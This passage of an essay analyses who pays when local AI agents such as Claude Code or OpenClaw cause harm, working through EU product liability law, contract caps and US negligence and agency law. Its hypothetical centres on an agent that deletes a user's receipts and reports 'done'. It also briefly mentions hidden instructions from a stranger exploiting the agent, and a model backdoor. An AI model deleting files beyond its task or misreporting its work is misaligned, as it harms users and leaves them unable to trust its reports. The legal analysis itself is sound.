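OpenClaw at least has a foundation that a regulator can contact. A smaller project might have one anonymous maintainer, or none after a few months. Regulators would then have to turn to companies that distribute the program, host its plugins or sell products based on it. Microsoft, for example, could receive an order about Scout even if nobody could enforce one against the developers who wrote the OpenClaw code inside it. When someone runs an old copy with a downloaded model, there may be no company that can change anything, and only the user can install a fix.

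## Who pays when a local agent causes harm

A regulator's order may make an agent safer, but it doesn't usually compensate people the agent has already harmed. In the EU, someone who loses private files will soon have a stronger claim for compensation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it expressly covers software. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Businesses that lose files still depend mostly on their contracts, as do most private users in the United States.

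### Software as a product

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, so Claude Code is a product. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Claude, the hosted model, is probably a "related service", meaning a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Related services within the manufacturer's control count as components, so Anthropic should be responsible for Claude as part of Claude Code, even though the model is never stored on the user's computer.

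Information isn't a product, and neither is "the mere source code of software", so Anthropic could argue that `tidy.py` was only text. That argument is weak when Claude Code also ran the script. It would be stronger if the user had copied a script from claude.ai and run it by hand.

The new directive's start date causes more trouble, because the old directive, from 1985, still governs products that reached the market earlier. The old directive doesn't mention software or data, and it does not compensate victims for the first €500 of property damage, a deduction the new directive drops. An update brings an older product under the new rules only if it modifies the product substantially. Someone who installs a new version of Claude Code in January 2027 can argue that it is a new product. That argument is harder to make if an existing copy updated itself, and courts will have to decide how the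 rule applies to programs that change every few days.

### Defects and the manufacturer's control

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and whether the product can learn. A later improvement doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so Anthropic could add a check for shortcuts without conceding that the agent was defective when the receipts were lost.

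The directive's preamble helps people harmed by agents in two ways. First, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. Second, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, because foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. Approving a dangerous command after 50 harmless ones is much the same kind of lapse.

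Still, an agent's mistake doesn't prove a defect. Most people know that models make mistakes, and a court may decide that the public can't expect an agent to sort every photo correctly. The user probably has a better argument against the agent program. Moving files to a trash folder instead of deleting them is familiar and easy to implement, so the public can reasonably expect it however good the model is.

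Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they released the product. They can't if the defect comes from an update, a missing safety update or a related service within their control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. Anthropic can update Claude Code and change the hosted model, so it could remain in control for years without receiving any information from the user's disk. But if it offers a security update and the user doesn't install it, Anthropic isn't liable for the missing update.

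A manufacturer also has control over other companies' components if it agrees to their inclusion. The preamble gives the example of a television advertised with a video app that the buyer must download from someone else. Making a connection possible or recommending certain brands isn't enough. Anthropic would therefore be responsible for a faulty MCP tool if it presented the tool as part of Claude Code, but not just because Claude Code can connect to it.

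A user who is harmed after connecting Claude to OpenClaw can still claim against Anthropic as the maker of a component that is itself a product. But the user would have to show that Claude was defective, and Anthropic would blame OpenClaw for leaving its sandbox off by default.

### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work, even in part. A freelancer with one laptop for everything could therefore claim for damage to the laptop but not for the loss of a spreadsheet that tracks both household and business spending.

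Manufacturers must compensate material losses, such as the cost of recovering deleted files. A user with a backup may have no such loss. Losing the only photos of a grandparent is mainly an emotional loss, and national law determines whether the manufacturer must pay for it.

Privacy breaches, discrimination and purely financial losses don't give rise to a claim by themselves. This rules out claims by job applicants whom an agent ranked unfairly. It also rules out claims over the email leak, though the GDPR has its own right to compensation. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

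### Free and open-source software

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Non-profit organisations are generally exempt, and publishing code in an open repository doesn't make the supply commercial. The supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price or requires personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

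The OpenClaw Foundation is probably exempt, since its software is free and OpenAI's donations don't count as payment for it. OpenAI probably isn't exempt for Codex CLI, because it supplies the program commercially. A company that builds open-source software into a commercial product is responsible for defects in that software, so Microsoft could be liable for defects in OpenClaw's code in Scout even if the foundation isn't.

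### Evidence in court

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If they present enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets and confidential information. The manufacturer may have to compile new documents and present them in a form people can understand. In the photo session, the user could ask for Anthropic's copy of the traffic, its tests of file deletion and any complaints about similar losses. Anthropic could ask for the user's transcript and settings in return.

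A court can order a company to disclose only the evidence it has. A claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible, and normally no more than ten years from the product's release. But the transcript on the user's disk and Anthropic's copy often last only 30 days. The directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a user might struggle to get traffic that only Amazon holds.

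Several presumptions make proof easier, although the manufacturer can rebut each of them.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | How it might apply to the receipts |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect | Anthropic withholds its tests of file deletion |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | From December 2027, Claude Code lacks a safe default that the Cyber Resilience Act requires |
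| An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage | Defect | Arguably, Claude deletes receipts when the user asks it to delete duplicate photos |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | Files disappear after a faulty deletion |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | The user can't explain how the model came to write that script |

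The second presumption also applies when a product lacks a logging function that the law requires. A company that leaves out such a log to avoid creating evidence could therefore be worse off in court.

The presumptions would be of limited help in the photo session. A claimant could already prove what deleted the receipts by running a harmless copy of the script. It is harder to establish how much safety the public can expect from an agent, and disclosed documents will not settle that question.

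A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the user's own fault contributed to the damage, but not on the ground that a third party contributed. If a stranger's hidden instructions exploited a defect in Claude Code, the user could claim the full amount from Anthropic. Anthropic could then try to recover it from the stranger, if the stranger could be found.

### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress.

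Germany has since joined the first group. Hausding (2026) reports in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that its parliament scheduled the vote for 8 October, and Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law passed and takes effect on 9 December. Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

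A directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties, so an Austrian user can't rely on it directly against Anthropic until Austria passes its implementing law. Austrian courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the user might have a claim against the state for implementing the directive late, but both routes would be slow for recovering a few hundred euros.

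National laws will differ somewhat. Finland excludes the "development risk" defence, which lets a manufacturer avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Germany keeps the defence for most products. Anthropic would gain little from it in the photo session, because programmers have known for decades that scripts can follow shortcuts into other folders. Reed Smith also reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording for the presumption about excessive difficulty, and doubts whether the directive allows this.

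### Four versions of the photo session

Suppose the user lives in Germany and installs a new version of Claude Code in January 2027. The lost receipts cost them €300 for a data recovery service and €500 in tax relief they can no longer claim.

In the first version, the receipts are private and the user has left Claude Code in its default auto mode. Anthropic says this mode protects against irreversible deletions, among other things, so the public can expect it to notice a script that removes hundreds of existing files. The user has a reasonable claim to the full €800. Anthropic's best defence is that an occasional mistake doesn't make an agent defective. No court has yet applied the directive to an agent.

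If the files belong to a company, it cannot claim under the directive, however serious the defect. The freelance accountant is a natural person but cannot claim either, because the data was for work. A client whose private letters were in the accountant's folder would probably be excluded too, though it is less clear whose use of the data matters. These claimants have to rely on contract or negligence.

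The third user is a private person who switched approvals off after reading a warning and accepting responsibility. The acceptance can't remove Anthropic's liability, because the directive doesn't allow a contract to exclude or limit it, but it is good evidence that the user knew the risk. Anthropic designed the mode, and many users choose it, so this use was foreseeable. But the public can expect less safety from a mode with such a warning. If the court found a defect and considered the user half at fault, it would award €400. An award of nothing seems about as likely.

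In the last version, the user runs OpenClaw with a downloaded open-weight model and probably recovers nothing. The foundation is likely to be exempt. The model's developer might not be, since a company that gives away a model to attract paying customers may be acting commercially. But the user would have to show that the model was defective when the developer released it, and the developer would blame OpenClaw's settings or someone else's changes to the model. If the developer is outside the EU, the user would normally turn to an importer or authorised representative, but a downloaded model may have neither.

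| Version | Likely result | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Private receipts, default settings | Anthropic pays €800 | Whether this mistake counts as a defect |
| A company's files | Nothing under the directive | What its contract allows |
| Approvals off despite a warning | Between nothing and about half | How a court weighs the warning against foreseeable use |
| OpenClaw with a downloaded model | Nothing | Whether releasing the model was a commercial activity |

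### What contracts leave to the customer

Anthropic's consumer terms of October 2025 cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. A customer on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $120. Under its commercial terms of June 2025, the cap is the fees from the previous 12 months. A company that paid $6,000 in that period and lost files worth $50,000 would bear at least $44,000 of the loss itself, even if it proved that Anthropic had broken the contract.

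The MIT licence that covers OpenClaw provides the software "as is" and excludes its authors' liability for any claim or damages. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan also passes the risk to customers, who bear losses caused by an AI agent.

None of these clauses can limit a claim under the Product Liability Directive. EU consumer law also lets courts disregard unfair terms and gives consumers remedies when a digital service doesn't perform as they could reasonably expect. Businesses have much less protection. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but the freelance accountant has to accept the standard terms and would do better to buy insurance and keep backups.

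Someone without a contract, such as the accountant's client, can sue for negligence under national law. They generally have to prove that the defendant was careless and that this caused the damage. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made this easier by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

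Some members of the European Parliament want the withdrawn AI liability rules back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October debate in which Socialists and Greens called for AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. According to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, the Commission defended the withdrawal.

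Kokalari's answer doesn't address the harm most local agents could cause, because the AI Act lets authorities fine companies but doesn't compensate the accountant for lost files, and its strictest rules don't cover ordinary office work. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, says some members of Parliament worry that neither people nor businesses are fully protected when a large company's AI experiment causes harm. Stanciuc notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. Reviving the 2022 proposal would help businesses, but its disclosure rules were for high-risk systems, so a coding agent's customers would gain less than the debate suggests.

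### Negligence and product liability in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI. State courts mostly apply negligence, which requires a company to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss.

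Suppose a check for scripts that leave the user's folder would cost $50,000 a year, and without it 100 users a year would each lose files worth $1,000. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so leaving out the check is negligent. But if only five of those users complain, the company may estimate the loss at $5,000 and decide the check isn't worth it. A court would ask what a reasonable company would have found out, and the injured user would have to prove that 100 losses were foreseeable from five complaints.

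Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and courts disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property. The company's contract may then cap damages for any remaining claims. Courts are less willing to enforce such a cap in cases of gross negligence, which is one reason Delta's claim of gross negligence against CrowdStrike matters.

A product liability claim may not require proof of carelessness, but courts haven't settled whether software is a product. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law strongly influence state courts, defined products in 1998 as tangible goods and similar items such as electricity. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims continue where they concerned the app's design rather than the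 ideas in its conversations. Claude Code should fit this reasoning better than a chatbot because it can delete files itself. But the ruling came early in the case, and other courts don't have to follow it.

### Agency law and Kolt's argument

Agency law governs people who act for others. If an employee damages something while working, the employer often has to pay, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so this rule doesn't cover software agents. A program can't owe anyone a duty or pay damages.

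Treating the program as a tool makes the user responsible for many of its dealings with others. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if nobody reviews the contract. If OpenClaw orders the wrong backup disk, its user will probably have to pay the shop. But the company behind an AI tool can be a legal agent of its customers. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant argue that Workday, which supplies applicant-screening software, had acted as an agent of the employers that used it.

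Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, makes broader use of this body of law in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). An employer knows less than an employee about what the employee is doing, has to give them some discretion and can't be sure of their loyalty. Kolt finds the same problems in AI agents, but doubts that the usual solutions of incentives, monitoring and punishment will work, because agents make decisions that people can't readily interpret, at a speed and scale they can't easily follow. Kolt therefore argues for new technical and legal infrastructure built around inclusivity, visibility and liability.

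The photo session supports Kolt's doubts about monitoring, since neither the user nor Anthropic could tell from "done" that the receipts were gone. It also shows a problem with tying liability too closely to visibility, because more visibility would help a court decide who was at fault but would take a long time to build, and people are losing files now.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging an AI program's conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and holding the people and companies that design or use it responsible. A court could then ask whether a careful programmer would have deleted files just because their names matched, and the answer is clearly no. It wouldn't have to decide what Claude intended when it wrote the script. The objective standard alone doesn't determine how to divide responsibility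 between Anthropic and the user, which is a harder question.

### US bills

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that the user was at fault.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would settle the question *Garcia* left open by classifying AI systems as products and letting people sue their developers in federal court over defects.

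A newer discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The draft has one Republican backer. It could help a company like Hugging Face after an agent breaks into its systems, or perhaps the accountant's clients. It may not help the user who lost the receipts, because a customer isn't obviously a third party. Lawmakers would also have to clarify in a final text how "unintended" applies when a developer intended the model to delete files, but not the ones it deleted.

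### Should a provider pay for what it can't see?

Providers have a fair argument against paying for accidents on users' machines. Anthropic can't inspect the disk, warn the user about the shortcut or stop a script that is already running. It also can't easily check whether a claimant ever had the 340 receipts. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argues that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. For lost files, that may often be the user, who can keep a backup.

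Providers make the most important safety decisions before anyone loses a file. Anthropic chose to start new sessions in auto mode and decided what warnings to show. It could have made deletions reversible without receiving more data. Paying claims carries a risk of fraud, as it does for every insurer, but the claimant still has to prove the loss.

A provider can also spread the cost of harm across its users. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), a case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand, Justice Roger Traynor argued that one injury can overwhelm a victim, while the manufacturer can insure against it and include the cost in its prices. If ten users in a million each lose €800, full compensation costs €8,000, or less than one cent per user.

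George Priest, a critic of this theory, argued in *The Current Insurance Crisis and Modern Tort Law* (1987) that liability is an expensive form of insurance and makes low-risk customers subsidise high-risk ones. His objection is strong for business losses, because one deleted production system could cost more than a million subscriptions bring in, and the business knows its own risks better than the provider does. It seems reasonable for a bank to insure its own servers. But when household files are lost, the amounts are small and few people have insurance for them, so the Product Liability Directive is right to make the manufacturer pay when the product is defective.

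The case for making the provider pay is weakest when someone runs a downloaded model. The model's developer may earn nothing from that user, didn't choose the agent program's defaults and can't change the copy on the user's disk. The developer should still be liable for a serious defect in the model itself, such as a backdoor it introduced. But holding it responsible for every OpenClaw installation would mainly discourage companies from publishing models.

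### Should liability follow knowledge?

Another proposal would make providers liable only for dangers they knew about. EU law already has a similar rule, under which a hosting service generally isn't liable for a user's illegal content until it knows about it. The proposal seems fair, because a company can't fix a fault it has never heard of.

Applied to agents, though, it would reward companies for not looking for risks, as the EU's reporting deadlines can. Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Under strict liability, a company pays for the accidents it causes even if it was careful, so it has good reason to learn about risks. Under negligence, that incentive depends on whether courts also examine how much the company tried to find out.

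A "should have known" test is better than requiring actual knowledge, but it could push providers to collect everyone's logs. Strict liability for defects largely avoids this problem. Anthropic would owe the same €800 whether it had received a thousand complaints or none, so it could choose the cheapest way to prevent the loss. A safer deletion command might cost less than a monitoring system.

A company's knowledge of a danger should still count against it. The early public warnings about Claude Code's email leak, for example, could help prove negligence. In the United States, a company that knowingly ignores a serious danger may also have to pay punitive damages. If companies worry that every report they collect will become evidence against them, lawmakers could let courts consider prompt investigation and repair when setting punitive damages, without changing the user's compensation for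 the lost files.
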